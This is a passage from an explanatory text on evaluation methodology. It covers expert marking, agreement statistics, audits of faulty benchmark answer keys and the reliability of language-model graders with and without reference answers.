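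Gorbett and colleagues also prove that this lower limit is the best one possible without further assumptions. If two models both accept a claim and reject its negation, they are both right if the claim is true and both wrong if it is false, but their verdicts are the same either way. The highest possible rate of shared error is therefore the share of claim-negation pairs in which both models accept the same claim. In tests of 15 open models, this upper limit was nearly useless. For the models' own yes/no verdicts, the median upper limit was between 71% and 94%, depending on the dataset, while the median rate of shared error was between 2% and 33%.

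The lower limit was more informative. After the team corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, it accounted for 30–78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. It accounted for fewer when the team read the verdicts from the models' internal activations, using classifiers trained on both claims in each pair. On three of the four datasets, only 5–39% of the shared errors then involved a provable contradiction. This training encourages consistent verdicts, so the remaining errors tend to be consistent too. A low rate of contradictions is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, especially for a model trained to avoid them.

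The evaluator also has to write each pair so that exactly one of the two claims is true. For example, "the variance is larger than 2" and "the variance is smaller than 2" are both false if the variance is exactly 2, so a model that rejects both has made no mistake.

A model with a settled misconception passes all these checks. If it treats a p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, it will accept that definition, reject its negation and give the same answer however the options are ordered. Two other models with the same misconception will agree with it, and only someone who knows what a p-value is will notice the error.

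## Collecting expert judgements and allowing for experts' mistakes

The evaluator of the hundred statistics questions needs statisticians to find out whether the models share a misconception about p-values. Suppose two statisticians mark the same 60 answers, chosen at random from the 300, and a third is available for disputes. How reliable their marks are as evidence of correctness depends heavily on how the evaluator collects them.

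### Choosing experts and writing a marking rule

The evaluator first has to decide who counts as an expert for the task. A doctorate in statistics should be enough for a question on confidence intervals, but perhaps not for one on censoring in survival data.

*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 77 research-level mathematics problems that require models to write proofs. The mathematician who wrote a problem also grades the proofs, from 0 (no progress) to 3 (a complete solution). To test this grading, the team had several people independently grade answers to 18 of the problems. Some of the extra graders rejected a proof because they didn't know that a theorem it cited exists and applies. The mathematician who wrote the problem is much less likely to make this mistake.

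When authors grade proofs for their own problems, an author whose solution is wrong may reject every correct proof. An outside mathematician therefore reviews each problem before it enters the benchmark, but the invitation to reviewers gives an estimate of 10 to 30 minutes for most reviews, which is short for a doctoral-level problem.

The marking rule comes next and defines what an answer must contain to count as right. In the statistics experiment, the models justified each letter they chose, so the rule has to cover whether a right letter with a wrong justification counts, and how to mark answers that name two options or none. Without a written rule, each statistician will invent one, and the two rules may differ.

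Such details can change a score a great deal. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) changed only the rule for scoring outputs from which a program could not extract an answer, and accuracy on the same outputs changed by up to 22 percentage points. Accuracy did not change for models that always gave a clear letter answer, so an evaluator who tests the rule only on clear answers won't notice the problem. A better test is to have both statisticians mark ten varied answers, compare their reasons, and revise the rule before the real marking starts.

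### Marking blind, twice and with room for doubt

Graders should not know which system produced an answer, because a statistician who expects the newest model to be right may read its justification more charitably. Schmitt and colleagues label the answers A, B, C and so on, shuffle the labels separately for each grader, and reveal the models' names only after the grader has graded all the answers to a question.

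The statisticians should also solve each question before they learn any model's choice or the question-writer's answer. If they already know that three models chose B, for example, they may only check that B looks reasonable.

At least two people should mark each answer without consulting each other. With one marker, the evaluator can't detect slips or estimate how common they are. Suppose each statistician marks 5% of answers wrongly and their slips are independent. They will disagree on about 9.5% of the answers, or roughly 6 of the 60. If an equally accurate third person settles these disputes, the share of wrong final marks falls to

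$$0.05^2 + 2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 \approx 0.7\%$$

The first term is the share of answers that the first two statisticians both mark wrongly, so the third statistician never sees them. The calculation is the same as for a majority vote among models and relies on the same assumption. That assumption fails if the statisticians share a misconception, because they will then agree on the wrong mark.

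Graders also need a "not sure" option. Without it, someone who can't judge an answer has to guess, and the guess looks like any other mark. Schmitt and colleagues offer "Not Sure" on each of the eight yes/no judgements that graders make about a proof.

The evaluator then has to report the unsure cases. Suppose the statisticians call 45 of the 60 answers right and 9 wrong, and can't decide on 6. Accuracy in the sample is between 75% and 85%, depending on how many of the 6 are right. Dropping them gives 45/54, or 83%, which assumes that the 6 are right as often as the other 54. That may be optimistic, since an answer can be hard to judge because its reasoning contains a subtle mistake.

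When the first two experts disagree, a third settles the dispute, preferably by marking the answer before reading their reasons. If the first two have to settle it between themselves, the more senior or more stubborn one may prevail. The third expert should be free to conclude that a question has no single right answer.

The evaluator should publish the level of agreement before this step, because the step makes the marks agree on every answer. Publishing both original sets of marks is better still, since readers can then see which answers the experts disagreed on and calculate any measure of agreement.

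### How far experts agree

In the grading test by Schmitt and colleagues, how much the graders agreed depended strongly on the question they were asked. The test produced 144 comparisons between two people's judgements of the same answer.

| Judgement | Same mark |
|---|---|
| The end result is correct | 93.7% |
| The model understood the problem | 81.5% |
| The answer contains invented facts | 74.4% |
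| The answer shows mathematical insight | 68.9% |
| The answer contains incorrect logic | 66.7% |
| Overall grade, 0 to 3 | 56.2% |

The overall grade had a Cohen's kappa of 0.40. Together with the raw agreement, this implies a chance agreement of about 27%, close to the 25% expected if graders used all four grades equally often. The low kappa therefore reflects real differences between the graders rather than lopsided categories, which caused the low kappa for the two eye specialists who examined dogs. The differences were usually small, and 89.6% of the grades were within one point of each other.

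The yes/no rows look better partly because two options leave more room for agreement by chance. If both graders say "yes" at about the same rate, chance produces agreement at least half the time, so 66.7% on incorrect logic corresponds to a kappa of at most about 0.33. The percentages also leave out comparisons where either grader chose "Not Sure" or "N/A", which removes some of the hardest cases. All the figures come from only 18 questions, so another set could give noticeably different results.

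Even so, the gap between the first row and the rest is large. These graders mostly agreed on whether a proof reached the right result, but often disagreed about what was wrong with it. For a still simpler task, *Same Outputs, Different Scores* reports a kappa of 0.91 between two people applying a written rule to 40 model outputs on a two-option test.

An evaluator can therefore raise agreement by asking a narrower question, but may then measure something else. A model can reach the right number by a bad argument. In IMProofBench, the correlation between models' scores on short questions with a definite answer and experts' grades for the related proofs was only 0.51. If the aim is to assess proofs, marking only the final answer would be more reliable but less valid. For the multiple-choice statistics questions, the letter is the answer, and the evaluator can measure the justification separately.

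### Three sources of disagreement

When the two statisticians disagree, one of them may have made a careless error, one may be stricter than the other, or the question may have no single right answer.

A careless error needn't involve any failure of expertise, and it usually disappears once someone points it out. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a mathematics problem whose original solution gives the answer 6, while the benchmark's key has 12. The program that built the key had extracted the wrong number from the solution. Anyone who compared the key with the solution would have seen the mistake.

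When one expert is stricter than another, their disagreements across many answers mostly go the same way. Suppose the statisticians disagree on 10 of the 60. If the first passed the answer and the second rejected it in 9 of those 10 cases, the second is probably applying a higher standard. If neither were stricter, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen only about 2% of the time. The statisticians then need a clearer rule, for instance on whether an answer passes when it omits an assumption that any statistician would take for granted. Having the third expert settle the 10 cases one by one would only add that person's own standard.

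Three-quarters of the disagreements over the overall grade in IMProofBench were by a single point. A difference that small could arise because one grader was stricter, or because the other overlooked a small gap in the proof and gave one point more, and we can't tell which from these figures.

In the remaining cases, both experts understand each other's reasons and keep their marks. *From Small to Large* (2026), an evaluation of twelve models on medical questions, suggests how common such questions can be. An auditor examined 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, and a second reviewer, instructed to defend the published answer key, re-examined every complaint. The reviewer upheld complaints about 60 questions. Only 4 had a wrong answer in the key, and 2 had an outdated one. Another 15 had a second option that was equally defensible, and 39 were ambiguous or otherwise flawed.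 The auditor was a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, so these counts are a rough guide at best.

When a question has two defensible answers, an evaluator can accept both, reword the question or remove it. Forcing a choice between them would make the result look more precise than the question allows.

### How often expert-made keys are wrong

Experts also write answer keys, usually with more time and review than they have for marking. Recent audits have still found many faulty keys.

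Experts peer-reviewed FrontierMath, the set of very hard mathematics problems, before its release. Epoch AI also had experts re-review a random subsample, and they found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. Evaluating models revealed a few more errors. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, five OpenAI model configurations had missed out on credit because of faults in two problems.

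In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. It believed that most of the flags were valid and began a full human review. A month later it released a second version, with 135 of the original 350 problems corrected and 12 removed. These changes affected 42% of the problems, more than the AI-assisted review had flagged, so the human reviewers either found further fatal errors or also corrected less serious ones.

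If the subsample was typical of the whole set, the gap between 5% and 42% means that the second reviewers found only about one error in eight. The comparison is rough because they may have looked at an earlier and smaller collection. But an expert who doesn't spend hours re-solving a problem can easily miss a wrong sign, so an error rate from such reviews is better read as a minimum.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. Simple arithmetic can explain both effects. If a share $f$ of the keys is wrong and a model is right on a share $a$ of the problems, it scores roughly

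$$a(1-f)$$

because the benchmark rejects its right answers to the faulty problems. Every model loses the same fraction, so the order stays the same. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main set of the corrected version. If all 42% of the problems had originally had wrong final answers, the same ability would have earned about 50%. The real effect was probably smaller, because some errors, such as an ambiguity in the wording, need not make a right answer count as wrong.

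Rankings can change much more when models are close to the maximum score, because a few bad questions then decide the order. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the questions were revised, DeepSeek-R1 went from the third-lowest score among the models compared to the second-highest.

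Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse concluded that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. Schmitt and colleagues cite this as a sign of substantial noise in the benchmark.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Alibaba then checked the whole set in two stages. In the first, outside specialists judged each question, its answer and the accompanying explanation, and several models attempted each question eight times. Internal experts weighed both kinds of evidence and approved 668 questions unchanged. In the second stage, two independent teams of experts each proposed repairs to the questions that seemed fixable, and internal experts chose or combined the proposals to produce 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remained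 uncertain, for example because experts continued to disagree or nobody available had the right knowledge.

The exam may have had fewer than 1,143 wrong answers, because ten of the team's 19 types of defect concern only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. The changes in scores are a better guide to how many questions had wrong wording or answers. Eight models gained 7 to 10 points on average from the revision, and 30 to 40 points on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong. If the whole gain came from such questions, they made up about a sixth to a third of the exam.

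Even this estimate could be too high. The reviewers saw models' attempts at both stages, and a reviewer who is unsure may lean towards the answer that several models gave. Some of the gain would then come from changing keys to match the models' answers, whether or not those answers were right.

Benchmark users have so far had to find out about such problems case by case. Epoch AI began publishing regular reviews of benchmark quality in October 2026, as Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief*.

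### Finding faulty keys from models' answers

Having experts re-solve every question in every benchmark is too expensive, so auditors use models' answers to choose which questions to check. The simplest signal is that nearly all strong models' answers to a question are marked wrong.

McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used this signal on statistics exams. They gave 15 models 90 questions, 73 of them multiple-choice, from high-school to doctoral level. Whenever at most one model matched the key, they checked the question by hand against the original exam. They found two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions. One of these keys, for a question about three descriptions of sampling methods, had swapped "simple random" and "stratified". The other flagged questions had correct keys. Some were just hard, some depended on an image, and some needed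 a result from an earlier question that the models had never seen.

Two wrong keys out of 25 can lower a good model's score on that exam by 8 points. The method also takes little effort, but its threshold is rather strict. The models averaged about 68% on the multiple-choice questions. If each erred independently and spread its mistakes evenly over three wrong options, then an average of between one and two of the 15 models would match a wrong key by mistake. A rule that flags questions where no more than one model matches the key would therefore catch only about half of the wrong keys. If the models share mistakes, the rule could catch fewer when they tend to choose the option in the key, and more when they tend to choose another.

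A more refined signal uses the order of the models. On a sound question, models with high total scores should do better than models with low ones. Truong and colleagues measure this with the *item–total correlation*, which compares the marks on question $j$ with the models' total scores:

$$r_j = \frac{\text{Cov}(X_j, S)}{\sigma_{X_j}\,\sigma_S}$$

Here $X_j$ is 1 for each model that matches the key and 0 for each that doesn't, $S$ is the total score, and the $\sigma$ terms are standard deviations. Suppose five models have total scores of 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50, and only the two weakest match the key on question 17. The correlation is then −0.87. Either the two weakest models correctly answered a question that the three strongest got wrong, or the key is wrong.

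Truong and colleagues proved that this correlation must be positive if the total score captures everything about a model's ability. They combined it with two related measures and had experts review the questions with the most suspicious values on nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where this worked best, 84% of the flagged questions were faulty. A language model can review the questions first and write a short justification, so the expert only has to check the justification.

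Assuming a single ability is a simplification, since a valid question on a specialised skill can produce a negative correlation if the models that are good at that skill are weak overall. The correlation also can't be calculated for a question that every model misses, because $X_j$ never varies. Those questions still need the simpler rule from the statistics exams.

No signal based on models' answers finds every labelling error. In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder reported a test on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they gave 5,406 questions to 12 models from three companies. On 69 questions, all the models chose the same option and the answer key gave a different one. The key was wrong in 63 of those,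 and the other 6 remained unresolved. One question was about an American buying an entertainment system made in China. According to the key, net exports and GDP both fall, but GDP doesn't change, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

Unanimous disagreement with the key was therefore excellent evidence of an error. But the models had unanimously disagreed with only 34 of the 85 keys that an earlier expert review had already corrected, so this signal missed the other 51 (60%).

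The overlap between the two searches gives a rough estimate of the total. If both covered the same questions and each found errors independently, the expected number of wrong keys is

$$\frac{85 \times 63}{34} \approx 158$$

or about 3% of the questions. Ecologists count fish this way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. The two searches together found 114 errors, which leaves about 44. That is probably an underestimate, because an obvious error is likely to turn up in both searches and a subtle one in neither.

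*Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) reports a similar result with different signals, which were derived from the probabilities that models assign to the answer options. These signals detected between 2 and 4 of 9 known flaws in another sample of MMLU questions.

### Why a person has to check the flags

At least 63 of 69 flags were valid on MMLU, but that success rate does not carry over to harder questions. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), all eight of a model's candidate answers agreed on more than half the questions in three medical benchmarks, and 13–22% of those unanimous answers contradicted the key. On a fourth, much harder benchmark, 79% did. Bad keys, shared misconceptions or both could produce such a rate, and the model's answers look the same in each case.

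*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) makes the same point with 1,500 questions about images. The models unanimously disagreed with the answer key on 134 of them, but the paper treats these only as candidates for correction. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time.

Checking by hand can also show what kind of problem a flagged question has. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) checked three questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Only one needed a new answer key, because independent evidence indicated that its key was wrong. Another was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice.

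Adding more model judges doesn't replace the expert. *Theoria* (2026) describes a system that checks informal reasoning step by step. The system certified nine answers that contradicted the answer key of Humanity's Last Exam, and four model judges then reviewed each dispute. The judges consistently favoured the system's answer in two cases and the key in one, and the other six were ambiguous. The paper concludes that at most one of the nine is a clear error by the system. That is true, but the system could have been wrong on as many as seven, because the six ambiguous cases remain unresolved.

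Checking only flagged questions can also bias scores upwards. If the key is wrong and the models give the same wrong answer, they receive credit and nobody checks the question. Auditors who examine only disagreements will therefore restore credit that models wrongly lost without removing credit they wrongly gained. A question about a popular misconception is particularly likely to be missed, because its writer may believe the misconception and the models may repeat it.

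To estimate how many such errors remain, experts have to check a random sample of the questions that nobody flagged. *From Small to Large* included such a sample, but used a language model as the auditor. The auditor found flawed keys in 65 of the 107 medical questions that all twelve models missed, and in none of 60 randomly chosen questions that all twelve got right. Even if it made no mistakes, zero out of 60 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%. The auditor may also have shared the twelve models' misconceptions, so people would need to repeat the check of questions that all twelve got right.

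### Whether fallible experts can serve as a standard

One could object that expert labels seem to be just another unreliable opinion, since experts give a proof the same grade little more than half the time and 42% of the entries in a carefully reviewed set of problems need changes. On this view, an evaluator might as well use the models' consensus, which at least costs less.

The objection fails because an expert label is evidence about a fact that doesn't depend on the expert, and other people can find the expert's mistakes by argument. The audits found mistakes this way. To show that the answer key was wrong on the GDP question, someone had to explain where the purchase appears in the national accounts, and anyone who disagrees can look for a flaw in that explanation. Counting votes, whether from models or experts, gives no reason that anyone could examine. Models can also supply arguments,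 but someone competent still has to check them.

This reply holds only if the people who recheck can recognize a good argument. That is least certain when models know more than the graders, when the graders are in a hurry, or when a wrong answer is very well written.

The AI-assisted review of FrontierMath flagged errors that expert reviewers had missed, and people were then able to correct them. Checking a suspected error is often much easier than finding it. For example, if a model flags a formula as failing for $n = 2$, a mathematician can check by substituting 2.

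Automated checkers have become much better at finding errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested them on research papers that evaluate public policies, each with one known error. The best checkers found 99% of the errors in July 2026, up from about 30% eighteen months earlier. The 99% figure doesn't measure false alarms, and an expert has to spend time on each one.

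The advantage shrinks when the expert has to confirm that a long argument contains no errors. A single substitution can't confirm this, and the grader may not know the methods involved. Some of IMProofBench's extra graders rejected proofs that relied on unfamiliar theorems, and time to look up the theorems would have helped them. If nobody in the field understands a result yet, the only practical check may be a formal proof in Lean, together with a careful reading of the statement it proves.

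Haste is a more ordinary problem. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes how paid experts spent two days at Harvard grading AI-written proofs for First Proof, a benchmark of research-level mathematics. Review of a typical proof takes half a year or more, but much of that time is presumably waiting, so the graders did not necessarily work less on each proof than a journal's referee would. They could not, however, put a proof aside and return to it a month later. Williams, a mathematician involved in the project, called the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task".

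An evaluator can use planted errors to estimate how often hurried experts miss mistakes. Suppose a colleague plants errors in 20 of the answers that go to the statisticians, and the statisticians approve 4 of those answers. They are then catching about 80% of errors of that kind. Planted errors may be easier to spot than a model's own, so the statisticians' catch rate for the model's errors could be lower.

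Fluent wrong answers are harder to defend against. Schmitt and colleagues found that a flawed proof often contains only one false claim or unjustified assumption, and that this step makes the problem much easier. The model tends to present the step confidently, for example as a consequence of a "well-known result". Different models sometimes take the same shortcut, which can give a reader a false sense of consensus. Models also rarely respond that they couldn't solve a problem, even an open one, so a confident tone is almost no evidence that an answer is correct.

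Asking a grader to read such a proof again, more sceptically, may not help much. In an experiment on models in *Unanimously Wrong*, an instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Supplying retrieved evidence against the answer changed 14–26.5% of the wrong answers and 3.3–5.5% of the right ones. People may respond differently, but the result favours rechecks that bring in something new. A second grader could look up each cited theorem, test a claim on a small case, or solve the problem before reading the model's proof.

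Statistics questions are well suited to checking by simulation. If two statisticians disagree about how often an interval contains the true value, they can simulate ten thousand samples and count how often it does. A simulation won't settle a dispute over the wording of the question, so in that case the answer should stay marked "not sure".

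## Using a language model as the grader, with and without a reference answer

After two statisticians mark a random 60 of the 300 answers, 240 remain. Each question has three answers, so these 60 cover only about half of the hundred questions, and the other half still has no answer key. The models also wrote a justification for each letter they chose, and no simple program can mark those justifications. The evaluator could use an LLM judge for this work.

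The prompt for an LLM judge contains the question, the answer, a marking rule and the verdict format, such as "correct" or "incorrect". The judge writes its verdict, usually after some reasoning, and a program extracts and counts it. Chehbouni and colleagues describe the main choices: whether the judge receives one answer, a pair or a list; which criteria it applies; and whether it receives a reference answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has ready-made prompts for single, paired and reference-based marking.

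Marking each answer separately gives a count of right answers, which is needed to estimate accuracy. Comparing answers in pairs only shows which of the two the grader picks, and one wins even if both are wrong. The grader may also pick an answer because it comes first, so evaluators often run each pair twice with the order reversed. Verdicts can also vary between runs, and evaluators commonly take the majority verdict from several.

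It is sensible to leave the grader as little discretion as possible. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), a program first compares mathematical answers with the reference by algebra, and the LLM judge handles only problems whose reference answer is in words. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a test of models on a graduate economics exam, gives the grader a verified answer and a worked solution. The grader then marks separately whether the final answer is correct, whether there is an explanation, whether its reasoning is equivalent to the solution's, and whether that reasoning supports the answer.

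### Comparing answers and solving questions

A grader with a correct reference answer only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, for example whether "0.05" matches "one in twenty". Without a reference, the grader often has to solve the question itself to tell whether an answer is right.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, turn this into a simple model. The grader works out its own answer and passes the one it is marking if the two match. Suppose it solves a share $c$ of questions with $K$ options, and its mistakes fall evenly on the wrong options, independently of the answer it is marking. Then

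$$\text{right answers passed} = c, \qquad \text{wrong answers passed} = \frac{1-c}{K-1}$$

On four-option questions, a grader that solves 90% of them passes 90% of right answers and about 3% of wrong ones. A grader that solves 40% passes 40% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. A grader that guesses solves 25% and passes 25% of both right and wrong answers, so its verdicts contain no information about correctness.

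A grader passes more wrong answers when it shares errors with the model it is marking. A grader that solves 60% of the questions should pass about 13% of wrong answers, but it passes 40% if it always makes the same mistake as the model.

In one test, Claude Sonnet graded answers from Claude Haiku. On research mathematics questions with five options, Sonnet could solve only 27% itself. Given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, it scored the right one higher 49% of the time (counting ties as half), which is no better than chance. On factual questions, 57% of which it could solve, it scored the right answer higher 74% of the time. Both figures compare answers to the same question because a grader could otherwise beat chance without reading the answers, by giving low scores to every answer on questions that look hard. On the factual questions, this effect raised the figure to 86%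 when answers to different questions were also compared.

Four graders from other model families showed the same contrast between mathematics and factual questions. An evaluator should be careful about taking $c$ from a published benchmark score. On GPQA Diamond, Sonnet scored 84% on the questions it finished within its word limit, but 63% when unfinished questions counted as failures.

The model underestimates the grader's accuracy when the grader can check an answer without solving the question. For example, the grader can reject a variance of −2 without knowing the true value. Chen, Wei and colleagues limit their claim to questions with a single right answer and no such shortcut.

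### An experiment with finance professionals

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) compared language models' grades with experts' marks. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions from scratch. Each question and its worked solution took about an hour to write and verify. One is about how a two-year telephone lease affects a set of accounts. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a widely used chat benchmark.

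Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Three people marked each response as correct, incorrect or not sure, with the finance professionals marking the finance questions. They had the worked solutions and were told to reject a response if any part of it was wrong. All three gave the same definite verdict on 54% of the responses. The team excluded the 14% that had no majority or a majority of "not sure", and used the majority verdict for the rest. The exclusions probably raise the model graders' measured accuracy, since responses that divide experts are likely to be hard for a model to mark too.

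Five of the six models then graded responses, and each model's grade was the majority of five runs. They graded with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with the expert's answer. People had also marked the graders' own answers, so the results could be split by whether the grader had answered the question correctly. The table gives Cohen's kappa between three of the graders and the human marks in paired marking, where each pair had one right and one wrong response.

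| Grader | Its own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

With its own answer as the reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others. With an expert reference, its kappa on those other questions rose to 0.83. The pairs were the same in both cases, so the rise must come from the expert reference, and the low kappa can't be explained just by those questions attracting responses that are hard to mark.

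Having a reference could matter more than the size of the grader. In single marking, the small Qwen model with expert references had a kappa of about 0.55, whether or not it could answer the question itself. GPT-4o without references had a kappa of 0.46 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on those it couldn't.

An expert doesn't have to write the reference answer. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five graders had an overall kappa of 0.61 when given its own solutions, which people had confirmed. Their kappa was 0.69 with the experts' solutions and 0.46 with no reference, and the margins of error for 0.61 and 0.69 overlap. A statistician can therefore save time by checking a model's worked solution instead of writing one, but the check is necessary. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for the 40 MT-Bench questions, and 15 of them had a wrong final answer or invalid reasoning.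 MT-Bench gives its graders such references by default on these questions, so many published scores presumably depend on them.

### Newer graders and harder questions

All the graders in that experiment are now obsolete. Current models would probably answer most of the finance questions correctly, so they could grade most of the responses without a reference answer. Grading answers to easy questions is nearly a solved problem. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), GPT-5-mini agreed with the majority of five doctoral students on 99 of 100 answers to trivia questions.

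But an evaluator learns little from questions that every strong model gets right. Useful benchmarks contain questions on which models still fail, and a grader of similar ability will fail on many of the same ones. This problem persists as models improve, because evaluators move to harder questions.

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, found the same result with Claude Opus 5.5. They used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, typically about the median efficiency across many published devices. A program computed the correct answers from 45,441 device records, so the experiment needed no expert labels. Six systems built on the small model Qwen3-14B wrote 4,530 answers, and 20.4% were correct.

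| What Opus 5.5 received | Kappa with the computed answers | Wrong answers passed | Right answers rejected | Accuracy it reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question, answer and reference | 0.98 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| Question, answer and retrieved passages | 0.58 | 8.9% | 33.2% | 20.8% |
| Question and answer only | 0.56 | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |

Without the reference, Opus agreed with the computed answers 84.9% of the time, only 5.3 percentage points more than the 79.6% a grader would get by rejecting everything.

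The retrieved passages barely helped, because eight passages can't establish a median over hundreds of papers. A human expert would have the same trouble without the database, so this test is harsher than the statistics questions, which a good enough model could solve from the prompt alone. Even when the answer was in a single paper, Opus without a reference marked 35% of the wrong answers correct, often because the paper reported several devices and the answer gave a plausible figure for the wrong one.

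The accuracy in the middle row, 20.8%, is close to the true 20.4% only because Opus's errors happened to cancel out. Out of every 1,000 answers, 204 were right, and Opus rejected about 68 of them. It also accepted about 71 of the 796 wrong answers. If 60% of the answers had been right, the same error rates would have produced a reported accuracy of about 44%. An evaluator who trusted the grader because of this close match could therefore badly underestimate a stronger model's accuracy.

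When given reference answers, current graders do well even on very hard questions. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten models 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, together with the reference answers. They varied the prompt and the amount of reasoning to create 60 graders, which were right 96.5% of the time on average. This figure is somewhat inflated because the majority verdict was treated as correct wherever at least 90% of the graders agreed. People judged only the other 47 answers, and the published figures imply that the graders were wrong on at least 18% of those.

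### Wrong and incomplete references

A grader that relies on a reference answer will repeat the reference's mistakes. Krumdick and colleagues tested this by having people edit correct solutions to reach a wrong result in the same style. With these as references, the graders' overall kappa with the human marks was 0.21, compared with 0.46 with no reference. A solution to an unrelated question did not lower agreement (kappa 0.50), presumably because the graders could detect that it was irrelevant.

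More recent graders also follow false solutions. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mark answers to 1,151 school and university physics questions. Giving the models official solutions brought their marks closer to those of human markers, and giving them false solutions moved their marks further away. The false solutions did not disrupt the ranking of the answers, so rank correlation alone would not have revealed that the solutions were false.

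Some graders ignore the reference answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the true answers to factual questions with other names or terms and told the graders to mark against the replacements. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o followed the instruction 98.5% of the time with the original references but only 49.8% with the replaced ones. It often rejected an answer that matched the reference because the answer conflicted with what the model had learned in training. GPT-5's rate fell by at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four question sets.

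A grader that overrules a false reference gives the right mark, and Krumdick and colleagues saw a few cases of this. The habit is still undesirable, because the grader will also overrule a true reference whenever it is wrong about the answer. It is better to have the grader mark strictly against the reference and separately flag any reference it judges to be wrong, so that a statistician can check it. The newer graders follow the reference more closely, so errors in it matter more.

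References can also be correct but incomplete. Some references in *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of human-written puzzles, were originally incomplete, so the grader accepted partial answers to puzzles with several parts. Replacing them with complete references changed each model's accuracy by at most 2.8 points and lowered the stronger models' scores. The effect was small partly because the grader also had the full accepted solution. For the statistics questions, a reference should include the reasoning if the grader will mark the justifications.

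### Rubrics, panels and related models

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that longer prompts with a rubric (detailed marking rules) and examples hardly changed how often graders were right, but the share of errors in which they marked a wrong answer as correct fell by 28.9 percentage points. Switching to a different model changed that share by up to 56.1 points.

Such shifts affect a model's score even when the grader's accuracy stays the same. Suppose two graders each make 20 mistakes on 600 answers. If one passes 16 wrong answers and rejects 4 right ones, the model's score will be 2 points too high, and if the other does the reverse, the score will be 2 points too low. Two research groups with equally accurate graders could report scores 4 points apart for the same model.

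A grader may also fail to apply its rubric. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compares model graders with experts on mathematics written by people. The model graders tended to be generous when a solution seemed to be heading the right way, and sometimes identified the student's key error but still gave too many marks. Reading a grader's explanation is therefore not enough to check its mark.

Graders on a panel make overlapping errors, just as answerers on a panel do. In *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025), five models voted on answers to hard questions without reference answers. Of the answers the majority passed, 18% were right, compared with 22% of those passed by the best-known member, OpenAI's o3, on its own. The weaker members had outvoted o3. Panels do help in other cases. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which a panel of small graders from different families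 tracked human ratings better than one large grader did.

When two graders use the same reference answer, the second mostly agrees with the first. In the economics exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 1,485 of a subsample of 1,491 answers that Grok 4.3 had passed. This agreement shows that the result hardly depends on which of the two models does the marking. It can't reveal a mistake in the worked solution, because both models graded against that solution.

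Results from a grader related to the model it marks call for extra caution. Krumdick and colleagues found that graders passed wrong responses more often when the responses were their own. The gap was largest when graders had no reference answer or used their own answer as the reference, and it shrank when they had an expert's reference. Graders could favor their own wrong responses without preferring a familiar style, because a grader that repeats its original mistake will pass the wrong answer.

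One of Han and colleagues' six systems had no access to the literature and was right only 4.2% of the time. When grading without references, Qwen3-14B, which had written all the answers, passed 68% of this system's wrong answers and ranked it first. In *Puzzling-Bench*, where the graders had references, weak graders were uniformly too lenient or too strict and did not favour their own model family. Choosing a grader from a different developer is an easy precaution, but a good reference seems to help more.

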